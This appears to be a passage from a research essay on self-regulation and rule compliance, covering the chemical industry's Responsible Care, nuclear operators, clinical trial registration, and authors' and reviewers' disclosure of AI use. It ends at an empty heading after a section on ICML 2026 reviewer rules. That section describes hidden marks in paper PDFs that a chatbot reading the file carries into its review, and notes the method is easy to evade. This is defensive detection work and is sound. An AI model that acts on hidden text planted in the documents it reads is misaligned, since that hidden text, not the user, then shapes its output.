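The chemical industry tried something more demanding than publishing a code. Its reputation collapsed between 1980 and 1990, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent over the decade, and most did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join. It had ten guiding principles and six codes with over 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to dealing with neighbours.

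The codes prescribed actions but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could meet it by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members but had not expelled any by the end of the 1990s. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust rules often limit how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

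King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the programme to test two opposing predictions. The first, based on DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures, was that members would improve faster than non-members. Even without formal penalties, chief executives might shame laggards at meetings, members might absorb new values, and companies might learn better techniques from one another. The second, from economics, was that membership would shield poor performers. If an association cannot keep them out, they will join to hide among the good ones (adverse selection), and if it cannot see what members do, members will adopt the standard without doing the work (moral hazard). After an accident, a company could also cite its membership as evidence that it had not been negligent.

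American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, so King and Lenox could measure pollution directly. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996 and tracked 246 chemicals. Because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, they weighted each by the size of accidental spill that triggers a legal duty to report it:

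weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ reporting threshold in pounds)

The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released a pound of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would therefore score 1 + 1 = 2. Large plants naturally emit more, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each narrow branch of the industry and each year, King and Lenox therefore estimated how much a plant of a given size should emit, and subtracted this from what it did emit:

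relative emissions = actual − expected for a plant of that size, branch and year

A positive score means the plant is dirtier than its peers. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by each plant's share of the firm's production.

The firms that joined were larger, better known and more concentrated on chemicals, as one would expect of companies with more reputation to lose. They also polluted more than comparable firms. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox instead compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This second comparison can detect an effect only among firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those. The sample had 130 members in 1990 and only 160 in 1996. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme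 did harm, and more confident that it did not make members improve faster.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at their previous pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped anyway, by turning the attention of activists and regulators towards companies outside it. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier from the start. Lenox later told the student newspaper Duke Chronicle that the general improvement came mainly from public pressure and greater efficiency (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

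In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raised a serious objection to these results. Firms choose whether to join, and their reasons may distort the comparison. The programme will look ineffective if firms join because they are struggling to cut pollution, and effective if they join because they were about to clean up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also distrusted the figures that King and Lenox used to estimate changes in plant size, because companies reported them inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

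To get around the first problem, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the circumstances of a firm's other plants, which affect whether the firm joins but do not directly affect the plant under study. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes more attractive for the whole company, but the pressure does not itself cut pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The method relies on the debatable assumption that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another.

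An early version of their study also found no average reduction in pollution relative to employment and, in a few of its models, an increase of 7 to 9 percent in toxic air pollution by the same measure. The published version, which covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel three to four years of progress. The estimated harm changed considerably between versions, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but neither of the two research teams, which used different methods, found a benefit.

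King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can see what each company does. The chemical industry moved partway towards this. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify, and from 2005 all members had to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and finds no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Outside checks are evidently not enough, since a certifier can confirm that a company has the required management system while its emissions stay the same. This is what Bromley and Powell mean by a gap between means and ends.

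### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

A well-known success of industry self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the fact that one company's accident could ruin them all. INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other operators, who know where to look. The industry's insurer considers INPO's assessments when it sets premiums, so a poor inspection can cost the operator money.

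INPO also had the government behind it. According to King and Lenox, it twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. The commission then did its own inspection and in one case ordered the plant to shut down. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Operators had reason to listen to their peers because ignoring them could bring in the regulator.

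Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. His evidence is a detailed case study, and a comparison would be difficult. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly all firms usually join such programmes at the same time, which leaves no outsiders to compare them with. The government also tightened its own supervision after Three Mile Island, which may explain some of the improvement. King and Lenox add that nuclear operators were few and that regulation shielded them from competition. An operator could spend more on safety without the risk of losing customers to a careless rival, which a chemical company might face.

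### Registering clinical trials

Medical editors had no regulator to call on when they tried to stop researchers from hiding clinical trials. A drug company that ran ten trials could publish only the two that went well. Researchers could also change a trial's primary outcome, the main result it was designed to measure, after seeing the data. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its journals would consider a trial only if its organisers had entered it in a public registry before the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling from July 2005, and older trials had until mid-September of that year to register. A 1997 US law had already required some trials to be registered, but many companies had ignored it.

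The effect on registration was immediate. Zarin, Tse and Ide, who worked on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, an increase of 73 percent. Editors' refusal to publish unregistered trials had achieved what the law had not. Congress extended the legal duty to register in 2007, so later growth was not due to the journals alone. According to Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, the committee still tells editors to require registration by the time the first participant enrols.

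Researchers' use of the registry was less impressive. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology published in leading journals, including many outside the ICMJE.

| What Mathieu and colleagues found | Trials | Share of 323 |
|---|---|---|
| No registration at all | 89 | 28% |
| Registered only after the trial had ended | 45 | 14% |
| Registered before the end, with a clear primary outcome | 147 | 46% |
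| Of those 147, published a different primary outcome | 46 | 14% |
| Of those 147, published the outcome they had registered | 101 | 31% |

The remaining 42 trials had an unclear or missing outcome in the registry. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the direction of the change in 23 of the 46 trials with a changed outcome, and in 19 of those 23 it favoured a statistically significant result. The changes were visible in the registry, but the papers' editors and reviewers had either not looked or not objected.

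A simple inequality helps to explain why registration rose so sharply while other problems persisted. Leaving conscience aside, a person has reason to follow a rule when

cost of complying < chance that someone notices a breach × value of what they would lose

Suppose that publishing in a top journal is worth 100 points to a researcher, and that registering a trial might take away 1 point in effort. If an editor who asks for a registration number notices a missing one nine times out of ten, the expected loss from not registering is 90, so nearly everyone registers. Reporting a disappointing primary outcome honestly might take away 20 points, because the paper would go to a lesser journal. If reviewers compare the paper with the registry only one time in twenty, the expected loss from switching to a different primary outcome is 5, so the researcher gains by switching. The penalty is the same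 in both of these invented cases, but the chance of detection and the burden of complying differ.

Registration may still have improved the evidence that doctors rely on. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, when investigators had to declare their outcomes in advance, only two did. There are other possible explanations, since medical care had improved and new drugs had to outperform a better standard of treatment. But a fall from 57 to 8 percent is what one would expect if researchers had less freedom to choose their outcomes afterwards.

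### The list that ICMJE closed

The ICMJE's list of journals that claimed to follow its Recommendations had none of the registration rule's strengths. An editor who wanted a journal listed asked the committee. Listing did not make the journal a member, and the committee made clear that it was not a certification. The committee nevertheless hoped the list would help promote good publishing standards.

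ICMJE announced in May 2025 that it had dropped the list, citing false claims that it could not check and an increase in predatory publishing. Predatory journals charge authors a fee and provide little or no real peer review. They have more to gain than an honest journal from a free association with *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which don't need the association. King and Lenox would recognise this as adverse selection, though here a journal could join by sending one message.

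The committee could not expel the offenders because it did not know which ones they were, so it withdrew the whole list, which also removed journals that had followed the Recommendations faithfully. The same committee was responsible for trial registration, but in that case its members controlled access to their own pages and, in 2005, could ask every author for a registration number. With the list, they were vouching for other people's journals without inspecting them.

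### When talk runs ahead of practice

Some scholars think critics of decoupling ask for too much consistency. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) argues that companies' grand statements about social responsibility can bring about change even when the companies do not yet live up to them. A company that describes what it would like to be gives its staff a goal and its critics a text to quote back at it. If people punished every gap between words and deeds, companies would promise only what they already do and have less reason to improve.

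Two studies from other fields make this plausible. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) interviewed people involved in the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard under which banks assess the environmental and social risks of the large projects they finance. They described a creeping commitment, in which banks that had signed partly for their image found it increasingly hard to go back on what they had said. Hallett (2010) spent time in an American primary school that had long treated official accountability rules as a formality. When a new principal began to enforce them, a process sociologists call recoupling, the teachers experienced the change as turmoil. The change required an insider who believed in the rules and had authority over the teachers.

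Responsible Care is a harder test of Christensen and colleagues' argument, because it combined lofty talk with results that could be measured. The argument fits well in one respect. By the late 1990s industry leaders were publicly admitting that the programme had disappointed, which made sense only because the industry had promised more. The outside certification that followed was stricter than anything in the original codes. But it came some fifteen years after the launch and had no discernible effect on emissions. Companies' practice had moved somewhat closer to the written policy, but the programme still fell short of its purpose.

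The argument also gives outsiders no way to tell in advance which promises will become binding, because sincere and insincere companies will publish much the same statement. Christensen and colleagues have a point about the danger of punishing ambition, but their mechanism depends on someone remembering the promise and being able to check whether the company kept it. At journals, that person is an editor who asks authors about AI use. For chemical plants, people could check a public record of emissions, which existed because the law required it.

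### An observable act, an outside checker and something to withhold

The regimes that changed conduct had three features that the others mostly lacked. People could see whether someone had followed the rule, someone else could check, and anyone who broke the rule could lose something valuable.

| Rule | Observable act | Who could check | What a breach could cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM code, in the experiment | None | Nobody | Nothing | No observed change in decisions |
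| ICMJE's list | A request to be listed | Nobody | Nothing in practice | Many journals did not follow the Recommendations |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | A self-assessment without targets | Nobody appointed, though emissions were public | Membership, which the association never withdrew | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | A certified management system | Outside certifiers | Membership | No discernible effect on emissions |
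| Trial registration | A dated public entry | Editors, reviewers and any reader | Publication in a leading journal | Registrations rose by 73 percent in five months, but many were late or did not match the paper |
| INPO | The way a plant operates | Inspectors from other operators, then the regulator | Cheaper insurance and the right to run the plant | Much safer operation, according to Rees, with no comparison group |

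Six cases are too few to establish a general law, and these also differ in other ways, such as the number of companies and how fiercely they compete. They suggest that the conditions depend on one another. Responsible Care eventually had an observable act and an outside checker, but the checker examined things too far removed from the pollution. Registration had a strong penalty, but it worked well only for the part of the rule that an editor could check in seconds. The observable act has to be closely tied to the harm, or people will do it without reducing the harm.

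Public records let outsiders find gaps that the organisations themselves had not reported, a use that no professional body had planned. King and Lenox could test the industry's claims only because every large plant had to report its releases, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Mathieu and colleagues likewise depended on a registry that stored the date and the original outcome.

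Journals that require AI disclosure can withhold publication, and their editors are independent of the authors they check. However, editors may not be able to tell when an author has broken the rule. They can see that an unregistered trial has no registration number, but a paper written with an undisclosed chatbot can look exactly like one written without it. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) reviewed 80 recent articles in journals with disclosure policies and found declarations in 14. The text of the other 66 could not show how many should have included one.

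## Do authors follow disclosure rules?

To work out how many authors break a disclosure rule, researchers need to know how many declared their AI use and how many should have. Declarations are easy to count. To estimate how many authors should have declared, researchers have analyzed the wording of papers or surveyed authors about their AI use, but both methods have errors large enough to affect the answer.

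### Estimating AI use from adjectives

The largest study, by He and Bu, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026. They gathered the policies of 5,114 journals and collected 5,235,012 papers published in those journals between January 2021 and June 2025. One language model sorted the policies into four groups, another checked the results, and He and Bu settled the disagreements by hand. Most disagreements concerned policies that used words like "open" or "liberal" but also required disclosure.

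He and Bu did not try to judge individual papers. They used a method from Liang, Potts and colleagues (2025) that estimates how much of a large batch of text came from AI. Chatbots overuse certain adjectives, such as "pivotal" and "intricate", so a batch that contains some AI text will have more of them than people would write by themselves. For each adjective,

observed frequency = (1 − a) × frequency in human text + a × frequency in AI text

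where a is the share of AI text in the batch. Rearranging gives

a = (observed − human) ÷ (AI − human)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "pivotal" makes up 2 of every 10,000 adjectives in abstracts by people and 42 of every 10,000 in abstracts by a chatbot. If it makes up 8 of every 10,000 in the abstracts from one month, then a = (8 − 2) ÷ (42 − 2) = 0.15. A different adjective might give 0.2, and a rare one might give nonsense. The method therefore uses all the adjectives together and looks for the value of a that makes the whole set of observed counts most probable, which is the value that maximises

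sum over all adjectives of count × log[(1 − a) × human frequency + a × AI frequency]

The estimate depends on the comparison texts. Liang and colleagues had to generate the AI text themselves, and authors may use different chatbots or edit out the telltale words. He and Bu also warn that formulaic technical prose, or English by non-native speakers, can look like AI text. They checked their results with two other methods, which gave almost the same trend. One counted 110 typical AI words (a correlation of 0.94), and the other looked for words whose use suddenly rose above its 2021–2022 level (0.98). A commercial detector agreed less closely (0.66), but He and Bu could afford to run it on only 30 abstracts a month.

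The share of AI text rose from 2023 onwards in every group of journals. It rose fastest in the physical sciences, in open-access journals and among authors in countries where English is not the main language. It rose at a similar rate in journals with and without an AI policy.

Yet He and Bu found only 76 declarations of AI help with writing in 75,172 papers. They used a keyword search to find passages that mentioned AI tools and a language model to exclude those that described AI as a research method. The share of papers with a declaration rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimate that by then about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that declared it.

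### What the parallel curves leave open

Few of the policies were meant to curb AI-assisted writing, although He and Bu's title says they "fail to curb" it. Of the journals that required disclosure, 96.8 percent allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing. An author who edits a draft with a chatbot and discloses it follows the rule at these journals but still raises the estimate of AI text. He and Bu concede that preventing AI use may not be the policies' aim. Too few journals banned AI use for a good test of whether bans work.

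The comparison also does not account for when each journal adopted its policy. He and Bu recorded only which journals had one in January 2025, so a paper from the summer of 2023 counts as published under a policy even if the journal wrote the policy a year later. This makes any difference between the two groups harder to see. With adoption dates, researchers could compare each journal before and after its policy took effect. They would also have to allow for the months between submission and publication, as He and Bu point out.

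The statistical test is also not very sensitive. The AI share grew by an average of about 4 percent a month at journals with a policy and about 6 percent at journals without one, but the monthly figures vary so much that the test could not distinguish this gap from chance (p = 0.72). If the gap were real, after 30 months the AI share would have grown about 1.7 times as much at journals without a policy as at journals with one. The data are compatible with either no effect or a moderate one.

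The evidence on disclosure is stronger, although the press sometimes confused it with the evidence on use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported that disclosure rates did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy, but He and Bu ran that test on the growth of AI text, not on disclosure. They do report that two thirds of the 76 papers with declarations, or about 51, came from journals with a policy, and that those journals made up 70 percent of the total. If papers divide between the two groups as journals do, about 53 of the 76 declarations would be expected to come from journals with a policy even if the policies had no effect, and about 63 if a policy doubled an author's chance of declaring. The observed 51 suggests that policies made little difference, though the missing dates make this comparison less certain too.

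The ratio of 40 to 1 is a rough comparison. It implies that about 17 percent of the text in early 2025 came from AI, but that share of the text does not translate directly into a number of papers. A few papers written entirely by a chatbot could produce the same word counts as many papers that it lightly edited. The disclosure rate is also uncertain, since He and Bu had only 4,513 full texts from 2025, and 0.43 percent of those is at most 19 papers. Two thirds of the full texts came from journals that are mostly or entirely open access, because those were easier to download.

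The search for declarations probably missed some. It covered the methods, the acknowledgements, and sections with headings such as "disclosure" or "AI declaration". The pattern for "AI declaration" requires "AI" to come before "declaration", so it could miss a heading like "Declaration of generative AI". The search would also miss statements in cover letters, but only a few of the journals in the study asked authors to put them there.

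Many of the 40 papers may not have needed a declaration, since some journals exempt grammar checks. But even if three quarters were exempt, only one in ten of the rest would have followed the rule. The estimate would have to be very wrong for compliance to be widespread.

### Declarations on the submission form

Journals that ask about AI when authors submit a paper get more declarations. In April 2024 the BMJ Group, which publishes *The BMJ* and dozens of specialist medical journals, began requiring every submitting author to disclose and describe any AI use. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, analysed the 25,114 research manuscripts that 49 of the group's journals received from April to November. Authors declared AI use in 1,431 of them (5.7 percent), and 87 percent of those who did had used it to improve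 their writing.

The abstract of this study appears to misstate disclosure rates by region, and Alves (2025) repeated the figures in *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years*. The abstract gives a rate of 31 percent for Europe and 1 percent for Oceania, but 31 percent of the 6,523 European manuscripts would be about 2,000, more than all the declarations worldwide. The percentages are almost certainly each region's share of the declarations. If so, about 7 percent of European authors declared AI use, compared with 2 percent in Oceania, which matches the odds ratio that AlFayyad and colleagues report.

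Since 2023, the JAMA Network's 13 journals have asked authors whether they used AI. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) found that authors declared AI use in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts, or 2.7 percent. The monthly rate rose from 1.6 percent in September 2023 to 4.2 percent in May 2025. A later count, summarised by Awesome Capital (2026), found declarations in 3.3 percent of more than 105,000 manuscripts received through October 2025. That implies a rate of over 5 percent for the roughly 22,000 manuscripts received in the last few months of that period.

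These rates are far lower than those in surveys of researchers. EASE's *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026) cites earlier studies that put AI use at 28 to 76 percent. But those surveys asked researchers whether they used AI in their work in general, while the form covers one manuscript. Someone who uses a chatbot for half their papers would answer yes to the survey and, if honest, yes on only half the forms. That difference might reduce a 76 percent rate to 38 percent, but it could not plausibly reduce it to 5.7 percent.

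Two other studies counted declarations in published articles, as He and Bu did. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched the acknowledgements of 7,251 articles from *JAMA Network Open*. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* covers 2,046 research articles from 2025.

| Study | Where authors declared AI use | Period | Share that declared it |
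|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Published papers in all fields | 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1%, rising to 0.43% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | Published articles in *JAMA Network Open* | January 2022 to March 2025 | 0.2% |
| *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements* | Published articles in medical education | January to July 2025 | 2.5% |
| Perlis and colleagues | Submission forms at 13 JAMA Network journals | September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
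| AlFayyad and colleagues | Submission forms at 49 BMJ Group journals | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |

*JAMA Network Open* appears in both kinds of study, so it allows the best comparison. On the submission form, 4.1 percent of its authors declared AI use, about twenty times the share in its published articles. Part of this gap arises because roughly half of the published articles appeared before the journal began to ask about AI use. Even if all 15 declarations that Wolfrath and colleagues found came from the later half, the rate for that half would be only about 0.4 percent, a tenth of the rate on the form. The form also covers uses such as data analysis, which Wolfrath and colleagues did not count, but language and editing made up half of the declared uses across the network.

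The rest of the gap probably comes from how journals ask. When a form has a mandatory question about AI, an author who wants to hide its use has to tick a false "no", but anyone can leave a sentence out of the acknowledgements. Some authors may also assume that once they have told the editors, they need not tell readers. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* requires an AI statement in every paper, so its authors cannot follow the rule by saying nothing.

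### What the cancer journals found

Authors can still answer a disclosure form falsely. Estimating how many do requires comparing what they declared with what they wrote, which the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) could do for its ten journals. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a commercial detector over the abstracts, methods sections and reviewer comments in the AACR's submission system from 2021 to 2024.

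They first used the older texts to measure the detector's error rate. Of 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release, it flagged 40, or 0.22 percent. In 2024 it flagged 2,749 of 11,959, or 23 percent. At the old error rate, only about 26 of those 2,749 would be false alarms. It flagged only 10 percent of methods sections, which suggests that authors use chatbots mainly where style matters, and that studies of abstracts, including He and Bu's main analysis, overstate how much of a whole paper comes from AI. Alves, who heard Evanko present the results at a congress on peer review in September 2025, reports that many in the audience doubted the detector's accuracy. The low error rate on old abstracts is some evidence against that doubt, but false alarms may have become more common since then if people's own English has moved closer to the chatbots'.

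The association required authors to disclose AI use, but less than a quarter of them did, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). The association also found that, in the first half of 2025, the detector flagged the abstracts of 36 percent of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors declared AI use in 9 percent of all submissions.

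That does not mean three quarters of the users broke the rules. The detector could not distinguish text a chatbot wrote from text it translated or edited, and the rules may treat these differently. The association's instructions for meeting abstracts (AACR, 2025) require disclosure when authors use AI "to produce new text or other material". An author who wrote an abstract in Korean and had a chatbot translate it might reasonably conclude that the text was not new. Authors at institutions outside English-speaking countries were more than twice as likely to submit flagged text, so translation and language help probably account for much of it.

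Late in 2023 the association's journals also banned reviewers from using generative AI. The detector flagged 46 reviewer comments in one quarter and 34 in the next, a drop of about 26%, although the abstract describes it as more than half. The number then rose again, and in 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments, an average of 87 a quarter, nearly twice the number before the ban. The increase might have been steeper without the ban, and there is no similar group of journals without one to compare. But if the ban had an effect, it wore off within months. According to Briefly's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews*, the association now intends to screen all incoming manuscripts and reviews.

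Reviewers have less reason than authors to disclose AI use, because under a ban, disclosing it means admitting they broke the rules. No more than 0.9 percent of reviewers declared AI use at any JAMA Network journal. Alves also describes a survey of 159 peer reviewers in China, in which nearly 60 percent had used AI, mostly for translation and polishing, and only 29 percent had declared it.

### Why authors stay silent

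Many authors do not know what they are supposed to declare, including 74 percent of respondents to the Oxford University Press survey that Heaton reported. The more than 2,600 respondents strongly supported disclosure in general, but only 36 percent kept records of their AI use during their research, so many of the others would struggle to give an accurate account even if they wanted to. One respondent tried to make their AI use "undetectable" because they were not sure what to disclose.

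Editors are not much clearer about disclosure. For *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, Lingard, Driessen and Oswald (2025) interviewed 18 editors, most of them from journals on the education of health professionals. The editors agreed that a good statement names the tool, gives the task and takes responsibility for the result. All of them wanted authors to declare "substantial" use, but they disagreed on what counts as substantial and how much detail a statement needs. Some wanted authors to include their prompts so that others could reproduce the work, while one pointed out that the same prompt can give a different answer each time. Nearly half did not know how their own journal asked about AI in its submission system.

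Some of the confusion is about what counts as AI. A reader who commented on the Times Higher Education article had used voice recognition software for years because of a disability, and would resent having it placed in the same category as ChatGPT. The software is a form of AI, as is a spellchecker, and word processors now have chatbots built into them. In *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA*, part of an exchange of letters about the JAMA Network figures, Perlis and his coauthors wrote that the low rates probably reflect authors' differing views on which uses they should disclose.

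Other authors understand the rule but are afraid to follow it. In the Oxford survey, 44 percent worried that disclosure would harm how others saw their work. In an article for The Scholarly Kitchen, Avi Staiman, who says he has trained over 30,000 researchers in using AI responsibly, lists this fear first among six reasons authors don't disclose. A paper has to get past several editors and reviewers, and one with a low opinion of AI may be enough to get it rejected. Staiman compares researchers to drivers who have had a few drinks and trust their own judgement but nobody else's. The manuscript-editing company he owns has seen a surge in requests to remove traces of AI from texts.

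Experiments suggest that the fear is reasonable. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments, covering various kinds of work, in which participants had less trust in people and organisations that disclosed AI use than in those that said nothing about it. This was true whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people also judge colleagues who use AI to be less competent and motivated. However, the participants were reacting to brief descriptions, while an editor has a whole paper to read and may form an opinion from that. Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use, so staying silent helps an author only if nobody is likely to find out.

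The cancer journals' decisions don't show that editors penalise disclosure, although they are sometimes cited as evidence of it. Editors there rejected manuscripts with flagged abstracts without review much more often than others, wherever the authors worked, and Alves took this as a sign of bias against "stated AI usage". But the detector flagged text whether or not the authors had stated anything, and Evanko and Di Natale analysed past submissions, before the association had begun routine screening. The editors may have been rejecting weak papers, whose authors may use chatbots more. To measure a penalty for disclosure, a journal would have to hide a random selection of authors' declarations from its editors and compare the decisions.

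Journals promise not to penalize authors for disclosing AI use, but the promise is hard to keep. One of the editors Lingard and colleagues interviewed worked at a journal whose form assures authors that ticking the AI box will not affect the decision. That editor had seen colleagues write "they used AI, we need to discuss this" and thought the journal was "talking out of both sides of our mouth". Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, adds that a reviewer may mark down a polished paper because of its AI statement, but may also wonder why no one sought help with an important but clumsily written one.

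The preprint *AI Disclosure Without Protection* proposes that reviewers be required not to penalise disclosure, and that journals tell them how to interpret different uses of AI and give authors a way to complain. These rules address authors' fear of being penalised but would be difficult to enforce, since a reviewer who dislikes AI can always find another reason to recommend rejection.

The remaining explanation, one of Staiman's six reasons, is that authors know nobody checks. One of the two journals in He and Bu's sample that explicitly did not require disclosure, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, explained that its office could not screen for AI consistently. The inequality that explained trial registration applies here too, because an author who discloses risks rejection, while the chance of being caught for not disclosing is close to zero. Because the rules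 are confusing, an author who was caught could also plausibly plead ignorance.

Clearer rules would help authors who are confused, and a mandatory form would help those who forget. The BMJ Group's form left authors no way to forget, yet the disclosure rate was still only 5.7 percent, so confusion, fear and the absence of checks must account for most of the remaining nondisclosure. The survey and interviews cannot show how much each contributes, because researchers who deliberately conceal AI use have good reason to tell a pollster that the rules are unclear.

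### If every author complied

If all authors declared their AI use truthfully, and their declarations resembled those the BMJ Group already receives, nearly nine in ten would report using AI to improve the writing. Editors would learn almost nothing from this about whether the references exist or the analysis is right. As AI use becomes nearly universal, readers also learn less about a paper from a bare "yes".

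In *Disclosure is not documentation*, Cwik (2026) argues that naming a tool and a general purpose leaves out what matters, such as what the author entered, what the tool returned, and how anyone checked it. Cwik proposes brief records for language polishing and detailed ones for uses that can affect the findings, with patients' details removed. The scheme would make some errors traceable, but it would add work for authors, few of whom now keep any records, and Cwik has not yet tested it. Staiman reports that even under current rules, proper disclosure can take hours of extra work.

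More detail would help only if editors knew how to use it. In *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, the letter the JAMA Network team was answering, a reader, Mahajan, asks whether scientists have agreed on what counts as appropriate use of AI. Without agreement, Mahajan argues, they may be unable to judge how disclosed uses affect the validity of the research. This goes too far for some uses, because editors can see that a paper deserves a closer look if its authors had a chatbot generate data, even without a general theory of appropriate use.

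Full compliance could help editors decide which manuscripts need closer checks. Among the BMJ Group's 1,431 declarations, 87 reported using AI to generate data or other output and 44 to collect or analyse data. An editor could send those manuscripts to a statistician and skip this step for those that used AI only to polish language. But the information has to reach the people who assess the paper, and most of the editors Lingard and colleagues interviewed believed that their reviewers could not see authors' AI statements.

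Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, judges authors who don't disclose AI use more harshly than He and Bu, who describe their silence as cautious. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* (Bradford), Glynn compares it to hiding a conflict of interest and says "I would describe it as a lie." Glynn wants publishers to remove one excuse by dropping vague exemptions such as "light editing", and to retract papers promptly when AI use was clearly improper. The comparison fits an author who denies using AI after having a chatbot write the discussion section, but not one who honestly thought that a grammar check did not count. Hidden payments can also be easier to uncover, because a drug company that pays a researcher has its own record, which a journalist or regulator may find years later. The record of a chatbot conversation is usually in the author's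 own account, where editors cannot look.

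## Detection and penalties: conferences and courts

Machine learning conferences and courts have looked harder than journals for breaches of their AI rules and have punished more of them. Their records allow a rough test of the inequality that explained trial registration. A penalty deters someone tempted to break a rule when

chance of being caught × cost of the penalty > gain from breaking the rule

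If a reviewer could save ten hours by having a chatbot write a set of reviews, but would lose the equivalent of a hundred hours if the conference rejected their own paper as a penalty, the penalty would deter them only if they believed the chance of being caught was above 10 percent. That belief may be far from the true chance. This reasoning also applies only to people who know they are breaking a rule, and many of the lawyers who filed invented citations did not.

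### Two rules at ICML 2026

In 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned reviewers from using large language models. For 2026, when it received 24,661 papers, it offered two rules. The strict one forbade language models at every stage of reviewing. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

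In the organisers' survey of past reviewers, about 40 percent strongly preferred a ban and about 30 percent strongly preferred permission (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). The organisers therefore let authors insist on the strict rule and asked reviewers which rule they wanted. Only reviewers who had chosen the strict rule, or accepted either, had to follow it. This reduces the incentive to cheat, because the reviewers who most want to use a chatbot can choose the rule that allows it.

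Each paper had to name one of its authors as a reviewer, known as a reciprocal reviewer. The conference organisers could also reject the paper if that reviewer broke the rules.

To find breaches, the organisers put marks invisible to human readers in the PDF of every paper. A chatbot that wrote a review from the file would usually leave a trace of these marks in the text. The method identified 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to use no AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that the organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of each person's reviews carried the traces.

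The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the strict rule at one in ten thousand, and a person checked every case. They admitted that the method was easy to evade and had been publicly known for almost the whole review period. It might catch only the most careless reviewers, who give the file to a chatbot and paste its answer into the form.

### How many reviewers broke the ban

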